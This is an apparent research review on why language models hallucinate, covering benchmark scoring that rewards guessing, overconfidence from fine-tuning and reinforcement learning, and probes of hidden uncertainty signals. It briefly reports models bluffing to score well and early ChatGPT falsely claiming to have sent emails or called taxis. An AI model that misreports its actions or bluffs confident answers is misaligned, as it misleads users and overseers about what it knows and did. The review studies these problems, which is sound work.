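Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common all-or-nothing scoring is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench (real software problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level questions), each present a single benchmark.

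| Benchmarks | How they score responses | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Match with the reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with the reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Automatic check that the response follows instructions | None |
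| SWE-bench | The software passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | Rating from 1 to 10 by another model | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour bluffing over abstaining. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user, which could include an abstention, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that states 0 percent confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible error if they are all correct.

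The survey supports the claim that prominent leaderboards mostly ignore abstention, but it isn't a random sample of all tests. The full HELM collection, for example, includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. The ten benchmarks also measure different skills. Rewarding guesses about science facts could plausibly encourage hallucination, but IFEval mostly checks whether models follow instructions such as a ban on commas, for which abstaining would rarely make sense.

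### A case study with SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether accuracy scores would discourage developers from using a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, they gave SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

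They first ran the test without telling the models how it would be scored. They published accuracy and accuracy minus the error rate, so we can calculate the error and abstention rates to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Correct / wrong / no answer | The same with the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
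| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for the first three models and about a third for Claude, but accuracy fell for all four. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. In most of the remaining errors, a model gave matching wrong answers.

The researchers then added the scoring to each prompt. The next table gives average scores without and with the check.

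| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method now improved every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. But with no penalty, the researchers used a version of the check that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so the small gains there come from having a second attempt. The check also raised scores at a penalty of 1 when the prompt didn't mention the scoring, from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini. The main advantage of an open rubric is that a system can abstain when errors are heavily penalised and guess when they aren't.

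Stating a penalty of 1 helped even without the check. Grok's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, so these models could better choose which questions to answer when the prompt gave them a reason to. But they adjusted too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, even though the prompt made it worthwhile to answer only when more than 75 percent sure.

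These error rates are specific to SimpleQA, which contains difficult questions. The researchers ran the models with default settings and didn't try to ensure a fair comparison between companies.

### What a model withholds

The same article compares two smaller OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on the same questions.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
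| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to make its best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first test, o4-mini was more accurate but made almost four times as many errors. When the prompt asked both models to guess, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate. OpenAI's 2025 post reports the same pattern in a separate test. In that test, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent of questions and got 26 percent wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1 percent and got 75 percent wrong.

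GPT-5-mini also seems to have chosen well when to abstain. In the first test, 43 percent of the answers it gave were right. When asked to guess, it answered another 62 percent of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, only about 9 percent of the new ones were right. So this post-trained model could still separate questions it was likely to get right from those it wasn't, but whether users saw the difference depended on the prompt.

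### Imitating answers the model doesn't know

A model can learn to bluff from example answers even if nobody scores its responses. John Schulman described this problem in a public lecture at UC Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (available from Berkeley News as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of connected facts and described fine-tuning as learning a function that turns this knowledge into answers.

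Suppose a training example contains a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the answer "sci-fi". If the model already has this fact, it learns to report facts it has. Another example contains a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the answer *Solo*. If the model doesn't have that fact, it learns to make up answers, even though the answer in the example is correct. Training on wrong answers can instead teach the model to withhold facts it has.

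*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point about imitation in general. The model becomes overconfident if the people who write the examples know more than it does, and underconfident if they know less. The writers can't easily avoid this because they don't know what the model knows. Schulman expected the same problem when one model learns from another's answers, such as a small model trained on ChatGPT's output. The small model copies answers that depend on facts only the larger one has stored.

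Supervised fine-tuning normally uses log loss too, so this account has to fit with the argument from log loss. If every example question about an obscure film has a title as its answer, a model can reduce its loss by learning that a title comes next. It can still spread its probability over many titles and remain calibrated, which would explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found better calibration after supervised fine-tuning than after preference optimization. But the examples contain no phrase such as "I'm not sure", so the model learns not to express its doubt in words.

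Schulman described pretrained models as calibrated in his 2024 interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He also said that post-training has a different objective, which is to produce responses that people like and find useful. Together, the lecture and the interview describe a model that learns from log loss how uncertain it is, then learns from its post-training examples to answer even when it is uncertain.

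Fine-tuning experiments partly support this explanation. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, hallucination rates can fall at first and rise later. This would make sense if the model first learned how to answer questions and then memorised the unfamiliar facts.

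But fine-tuning may also damage what the model already knew, as it did in the small networks that Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on facts about new people. Both explanations predict more false answers after fine-tuning on new facts. To tell them apart, researchers could check whether the model is still correct when it has to answer, and whether it has become less willing to abstain on questions it could never answer.

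Schulman suggested including examples in which the model expresses uncertainty, questions a false premise or admits a mistake. Even a few such examples may have a large effect. Early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent emails or called a taxi, and he told Patel that around 30 examples explaining the model's limits largely fixed this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention. However, those limits are fixed for a model without the right tools, while its knowledge varies from one fact to the next. In his lecture, Schulman said that examples can teach a model how to express doubt, but that reinforcement learning is needed to teach it when. For that to work, the reward has to penalize errors more than abstentions.

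### Reinforcement learning without an error penalty

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and typically gives 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same question and compares them. With rewards $r_i$, average $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the strength of the adjustment for response $i$ depends on

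$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose that out of eight responses to a question, one is right, five are wrong and two say "I don't know". The correct response has an $A_i$ of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, so training discourages an abstention as strongly as an error. If the model gives the same wrong answer all eight times, every reward equals the average, so training on that question doesn't correct the mistake.

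Such a reward also favours overconfidence when the model never abstains. Unlike log loss, it isn't a proper scoring rule, and a model maximises it by always giving its most likely answer. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, a model's first choice is right 70 percent of the time and its second choice 30 percent. If the model answers in proportion to these probabilities, it is right 58 percent of the time. If it always gives its first choice, its accuracy rises to 70 percent, but its confidence in that choice rises from 70 to 100 percent.

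In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that unless training also rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on one response. Their proof shows only that at least one optimal model does. A model that divides its probability among several correct solutions earns as much reward as one that always writes the same correct solution.

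Their experiment gives better evidence that confidence rises in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, sampling eight responses per problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A measure that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though reinforcement learning improved accuracy.

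The model was in its non-thinking mode, a feature of the post-trained version, and was already very overconfident before this training. So the study shows that reinforcement learning made existing overconfidence worse, but not how a base model becomes overconfident. It is also unclear how the researchers measured confidence. They define it as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but a 500-token solution with a probability of 0.99 for every token would then have a confidence of only about 0.007. An average confidence of 0.88 would be surprising for long solutions unless the researchers adjusted for length.

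Ma and colleagues also argue that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. Correct responses tend to be more confident, so making them more likely raises average confidence. But in the main text's derivation, they treat accuracy as fixed when calculating the effect on calibration. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the two goals need not always conflict.

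Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also encourage overconfidence. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that this training relies on what human raters find convincing, and that their rankings don't show how much better one answer is than another. Raters may also lack the information to check a claim. If they prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, training will favour the false answer, even if developers use no accuracy benchmark.

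### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It measures calibration over all four options of each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It tests the instruction-tuned versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that distinguishes the user's text from the assistant's.

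Averaged over the six models, instruction tuning raised accuracy from 68.1 to 71.8 percent and calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. With the chat template, accuracy was 72.9 percent and calibration error was 0.22. Most of the loss of calibration therefore came from the training, and a little came from the template.

The researchers also measured each model's confidence in each of the four options in three ways. They recorded the probability that the model gave to the word "true", asked for a percentage, and asked for a description from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average calibration errors.

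| How the researchers measured confidence | Base versions | Instruction-tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Percentage in words | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Description from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The base versions were already poor at stating their confidence, although their probabilities were fairly well calibrated. This agrees with the earlier point that pretraining gives a model little reason to connect the percentages it writes to its own probabilities. Post-training made both the stated confidence and the calibration of the probabilities worse.

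A second experiment varied only who appeared to have given the answer. In one version of the conversation, the assistant gave it, and in the other, the user suggested it. On average, the models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability of "true", 18 points when the models gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose a description. The effect varied widely. For descriptions, it was 46 points for the larger Qwen3 model but only 2.5 points for the larger Llama model.

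Both versions gave the same evidence about the answer, so the model's knowledge of the fact can't explain this difference. One possible cause is that post-training rarely includes examples of an assistant doubting its previous response, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Presenting answers as the user's also improved calibration, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The models rated all four options, only one of which is correct, so their average confidence should be 25 percent. Anything that makes an overconfident model less sure of every option will bring its average closer to that figure, even if its refinement doesn't improve.

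### Whether benchmark scoring causes the guessing

Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best way to score well on most prominent benchmarks, but this doesn't establish that benchmark scoring caused any particular model to guess. Developers don't usually train a model directly on a leaderboard, but they compare models, datasets and training methods and may keep the ones that score highest. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

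The SimpleQA study shows how selection could have this effect, since a team that cared only about accuracy would have rejected the consistency check for all four models. But the study involved no model training and includes no records of a team making such a choice. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI and may have seen it happen, but they don't say so in their article.

Despite this incentive, developers are evidently willing to give up some accuracy for fewer errors, at least in some cases. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than o4-mini when the prompt didn't state the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions. Anthropic's report on its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, includes a "net score" that subtracts errors from correct answers.

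Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that training makes calibration worse because developers don't measure it. They found no calibration results in the public reports for any of the nine models they checked, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They present this as an illustration and report no new experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4 report is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI measured calibration and still released a model whose calibration had become worse. Measuring calibration may have little effect unless developers also use it to choose between models.

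The evidence that the training reward matters is stronger. Ma and colleagues found less overconfidence when the reward scored both correctness and confidence than when it scored only correctness. Because this comparison changes the reward directly, it tests the effect of scoring during training, but it can't show how much leaderboards influence the rewards developers choose.

To test the effect of selection separately, researchers could save many versions of a model during post-training, choose one by accuracy and another by a score with a penalty of 3, and compare how often each gives false answers to new questions. If the two choices were nearly always the same, benchmark scoring would have little effect through selection. If the version chosen by accuracy consistently guessed more, this would provide the missing causal evidence, at least for the models and tests used.

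## Whether the internal signal survives post-training

Post-training often makes a model's answers sound more certain than its accuracy justifies. The model may still compute a good estimate of whether it is right but have learned to write as if it were sure, or post-training may have damaged the estimate itself. Developers could display the estimate or train the model to state it only if it still exists.

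Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by probing the same model before and after post-training. Suppose a probe on the base model predicts which questions the model will answer correctly with an AUC of 0.80. If post-training only hides the signal, a probe on the assistant should also reach about 0.80, even if the assistant's stated confidence is 95 percent for every answer. If post-training damages the signal, the AUC should fall.

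The researchers have to fit a new probe to the assistant, because post-training may move the signal to another direction in the hidden states, where the old probe would miss it. They also have to label the assistant's own errors, which may differ from the base model's. A difference in error rates makes the probes' accuracies hard to compare, since a probe that always predicts an error becomes more accurate whenever the model makes more errors.

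### The same model before and after

Cohen and colleagues fitted linear probes to the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models. The table shows their average results for five sets of factual questions, for three sets of word problems, and for all 16 datasets.

| Model | Factual questions | Word problems | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
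| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the probes were about as accurate on factual questions after instruction tuning as before. The paper concludes that tuning significantly improves a model's ability to capture uncertainty, which is a stronger claim than its figures support. Llama's gain came largely from word problems, where Qwen's probes got worse. The figures are plain accuracies, so a change in how often the models erred could hide a small gain or loss, but they show no sign of a collapse. In the tuned models, the signal also peaked several layers earlier, and directions fitted on one dataset worked better on others.

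Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, reach the opposite conclusion for some reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before they answer. They report that probes became much less accurate when this training used only reinforcement learning or only imitation of another model's reasoning, and more accurate when it used both. However, nine of the ten probe accuracies in their table are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores elsewhere in the paper, which suggests that the table contains the wrong numbers. For example, one probe is listed with an accuracy of 15.5 percent on a model that answers 15.5 percent of the questions correctly, although always predicting an error would have been right about 84 percent of the time.

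The same study measured calibration separately, using agreement among ten sampled answers. Calibration error rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in a model trained only by reinforcement learning, and from 0.110 to 0.183 in one trained only by imitation. In a model trained with both, it fell from 0.146 to 0.120. Some kinds of post-training therefore make sampled answers less well calibrated, but this could happen whether or not the hidden states keep a better estimate.

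*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows models through more stages of training, but it tests information given in the prompt instead of stored facts. In OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning reduced recall failures from 194 to 58 out of 400 and raised probe accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed both very little. In an Olmo 3 model, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code reduced recall from 59 to 51 percent, while the accuracy of newly fitted probes showed no trend. A hidden signal would produce this pattern, although failing to detect a trend doesn't prove the information stayed constant.

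### Invented names in long answers

Most studies of assistants lack a matching base model, so they can show only that a signal is present after post-training. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, looked for such a signal in five instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They had the models write long, detailed answers about subjects such as court cases and famous people. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, searched the web to check every name, date and citation. The researchers then trained probes to predict, from the hidden state at each token, whether that token was part of an invented name, date or citation.

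The table compares the AUC of their linear probes with that of the best of three output-based measures: token entropy, perplexity (based on the probabilities of the tokens written) and semantic entropy.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, outputs | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | Llama-3.3-70B, outputs | Llama-3.3-70B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
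| TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

For long answers, the probes detected much more than the output measures did, partly because token entropy also reflects choices of wording. For short trivia answers, where wording matters less, entropy slightly outperformed the probe on the smaller model.

Errors in the labels limit how well any probe could score in this test. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labeling process detected 80.6 percent of them but also flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged names and dates. The probes are far from reliable enough for ordinary use. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of the correct items, the linear probe on the larger Llama model detected 65 percent of the invented ones. Obeso and colleagues tried stopping an answer whenever the probe's score rose too high, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way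 also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

It is unclear whether these probes detect the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, because a probe on one model also worked on text written by another, with an AUC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probes in this experiment had added LoRA weights, which slightly change the model's computation. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, likewise used the hidden states of smaller models to detect errors in text written by other models.

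A reader can't access a writer's doubts, so these probes must use something in the text or in the reading model's own knowledge. Obeso and colleagues found that larger models were better detectors and that text from smaller models was easier to check. Both findings would make sense if the reading model compares a claim with what it has stored. If so, an assistant could retain a signal that a name looks wrong even if, before writing the name, it had no estimate of its chance of being right.

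### Stated confidence in reasoning models

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a linear probe with the confidence that reasoning models state in numbers. They sampled ten responses to each of 1,000 questions per dataset. They trained the probe on 10,000 other questions from TriviaQA, using the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

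| Dataset | Answers correct | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The low error on TriviaQA is the least surprising result, because the researchers fitted the probe to right and wrong answers on that dataset. A constant prediction of 73 percent would also have been calibrated there. On EntityQuestions, the same constant would have had an error of 0.46, so the probe must have detected that the model answered fewer questions correctly. The probe also ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the stated confidence did (AUC 0.91 versus 0.81). The SimpleQA result is weaker than it looks, since a constant prediction of zero would have had an error of only 0.066.

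Results for Ministral-3-8B, a model from another family, were similar. Its calibration error on EntityQuestions was 0.627 for stated confidence and 0.043 for the probe.

The probe was much worse at choosing among several answers to the same question. When Xi and colleagues picked the response with the highest probe score, they did about as well as by taking the most common answer, and much worse than they would have by picking a correct response whenever one existed. Among responses to the same question, the probe's AUC was only 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Most of its success therefore came from separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Pretraining might produce a variable that marks unfamiliar subjects, and this variable would have the same strength and weakness, because its value would be the same for every answer to a question.

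But the study can't show that the signal came from pretraining. By the end of its reasoning, the model may have written "I'm not 100% sure" or tried several candidates, and the probe could be detecting traces of that text. Probing both the base model and the reasoning model at the end of the question, before the model starts reasoning, would avoid this problem.

The words a model uses to express doubt seem to come partly from a different source than its internal signal of uncertainty. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) trains one probe to predict how uncertain an answer will sound and another to predict how much the meaning of repeated answers will vary. Using both improves the detection of hallucinations, which the paper identifies as answers that sound sure when their meaning varies widely. Xi and colleagues cite this paper and a 2026 study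 by Kumaran, in which a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would submit an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. One direction in a model's hidden states can therefore carry information about its likely errors while another controls how certain it sounds.

### How recognising a name can switch off a refusal

Anthropic's 2025 circuit study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes such a connection in Claude. Features that lead to "I don't know" are active by default when someone asks a question. If the name in the question is familiar, other features suppress the refusal and Claude answers. Obeso and colleagues note that features like these affect whether a model tries to answer at all.

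A base model has little reason to refuse by default, so post-training probably created the refusal. The features for familiar names could predate post-training, since Ferrando and colleagues found such features in base Gemma models. Post-training may therefore have connected the refusal to features that the model had already learned in pretraining.

The circuit may also explain how an assistant with a working signal can still hallucinate. Anthropic's researchers suggest that hallucinations often occur when the refusal is wrongly suppressed. A familiar name could suppress it even when the model lacks the fact in question, because the signal reflects familiarity with the person rather than knowledge of each fact about them.

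### Probes that fail on new kinds of text

A probe may also depend heavily on the questions used to train it. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven short-answer benchmarks and tested them on long texts about 500 people, places, works and events. They split each text into single claims and had another model judge whether each claim was true.

The probes still separated true from false claims, but only modestly, and some came close to chance in several domains. Measures that need no training, such as entropy, often did as well or better for Gemma and Llama. Probes on raw hidden states had been among the best methods within the benchmarks, but they lost much of this advantage on new kinds of question. Simpler summaries, such as the highest token probabilities, kept more of their performance.

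These results, like the poor transfer that Cohen and colleagues found, are evidence against a single, general signal of doubt. They aren't good evidence that post-training damages the signal. Performance on new benchmarks also fell for Qwen-3-8B, the only base model in the study, so post-training can't be the only cause of the drop.

A probe can also fail on long text because it hasn't learned to use information that the hidden states contain. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. The probes trained on long answers transferred better, losing less than 0.05 AUC on trivia.

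### A weak probe after reinforcement learning

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues found the most direct sign that reinforcement learning might weaken the signal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining information from several paragraphs, and rewarded only correct answers. A linear probe on the trained model's last layer then predicted whether its answers were right with an AUC of just 0.55.

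This low score doesn't show that the information had disappeared. In the same model, the average probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.72. The model computes those probabilities from its last-layer hidden states, so the states during the answer contained information that the probe failed to extract. A probe on the middle layers, where other studies found the strongest signals, might also have scored higher. Damani and colleagues didn't fit the same probe to the model before reinforcement learning, so there is no earlier score to compare with 0.55.

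HotpotQA also tests a different kind of uncertainty from that about an unknown birthday. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the prompts. To estimate its chance of success, the model had to detect missing evidence as well as assess its stored knowledge.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward so that it also scored the model's stated confidence. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

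$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, so confidence far from the outcome lowers the reward. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The average reward is therefore highest when the confidence $q$ equals $p$, the answer's chance of being right. That reward is $p^2$, which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also has an incentive to choose its best answer. For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while a confidence of 1 earns 0.40.

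Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. If log loss replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right and an accurate confidence of 0.5 would earn an average of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem and that other proper rules with bounded penalties can too.

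The next table compares the stated confidence of three versions of the model.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Calibration error on six other datasets | AUC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

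After ordinary reinforcement learning, the stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying errors. The added term corrected most of the miscalibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The improvement carried over to other datasets, but a calibration error of 0.21 is still large.

Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty had a much smaller effect. This prompt lowered the calibration error of the model rewarded only for correctness from 0.37 to 0.34. The model rewarded for confidence had an error of 0.09 even when prompted to skip this reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

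In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) write the same reward as $2q-q^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. In their experiments, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose from 34.5 to 35.8 percent.

They also trained a model to insert a marker when it was unsure during its reasoning, early enough for a system to look up the missing fact. A correct response earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong response lost 2 points without it and earned 0 with it, so using the marker raised the expected score when the chance of being right was below about 57 percent. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38 to 59 percent. Accuracy also rose, from 18 to 29 percent, but part of that gain may reflect better formatting, since only 59 percent of responses had a proper answer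 line before training.

### Teaching a model to state a probe's estimate

Users of most commercial models can't run a probe because they have no access to hidden states. Xi and colleagues therefore used their probe to create training examples. They sampled 20 responses per question from a reasoning model and replaced each stated confidence with the probe's estimate. In one response, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and gave a confidence of 85. The probe's estimate was 66, so the researchers changed the 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer unchanged.

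Another model then checked that the wording of the reasoning still matched the new number. The researchers fine-tuned the base model from the same family on the edited responses. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average across the other three datasets. Giving all responses to a question their average probe score reduced the three-dataset average to 0.099. Fine-tuning on responses with the original numbers left the model nearly as miscalibrated as before.

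On-policy distillation, another common training method, can make a model overconfident. A student model writes a response and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token. The teacher may be the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as the correct solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Certainty* that seeing the solution can justify the teacher's near certainty, but the student learns to express the same certainty without having seen it.

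With one such method, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 90 to 97 percent. Its accuracy rose more, from 31 to 49 percent, so the gap between the two shrank from 59 to 48 points. The model was still extremely overconfident, but distillation didn't cause the problem in this case.

Zhang and colleagues keep the teacher's guidance for the answer but replace the confidence target with the student's success rate over several attempts. Average confidence fell to 38 percent while accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, which made the model underconfident by 12 points. On a test of tool use, the same method brought confidence to within one point of accuracy. The confidence target comes from checking the student's answers, so the method can work even if the hidden states contain no estimate before training.

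### Whether training uncovers the signal or creates it

Fine-tuning can teach a network to compute something new, so accurate stated confidence after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the network had the estimate beforehand. The P(IK) experiment by Kadavath and colleagues had the same limitation.

Guo and colleagues argue that training on confidence scores sharpens a structure already present in the pretrained model. Before this training, the model gave mostly high scores to both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, it gave low scores to many wrong answers, though the overall geometry of the hidden states that produce the scores changed little. Training the model to use the uncertainty marker changed the late layers more.

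A small change in geometry is compatible with either a new connection to an old signal or a new computation that takes up only a few directions in the hidden states. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to know how well a probe could predict errors on the same questions before training.

Damani and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence, because training on HotpotQA also made the model's stated confidence more accurate on other datasets. Stating lower confidence on every answer could have reduced the calibration error, but it wouldn't have raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.68. The model must have used information that distinguishes right from wrong answers across several subjects. It might have had that information since pretraining, or it might have learned a general way to check its work during reinforcement learning.

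Xi and colleagues' comparison of training labels bears more directly on this question. They labeled each response with either the probe's score or the share of sampled answers to that question that were correct. The share estimated accuracy better, but models trained on it were less well calibrated. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores contain only information that the hidden states already represent, which the trained model can learn to report, while the measured shares also contain variation that it can only memorise. That explanation would support the view that the model already has an internal signal. But the probe's scores may also have been easier to learn because they varied more smoothly between questions.

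When Obeso and colleagues trained added weights to detect invented names, with little to keep the model's behaviour the same, some models began to express uncertainty more often. The training labels marked only which names and dates were false, so this unplanned effect also suggests a link between detecting errors and expressing doubt, though the researchers describe the change as anecdotal.
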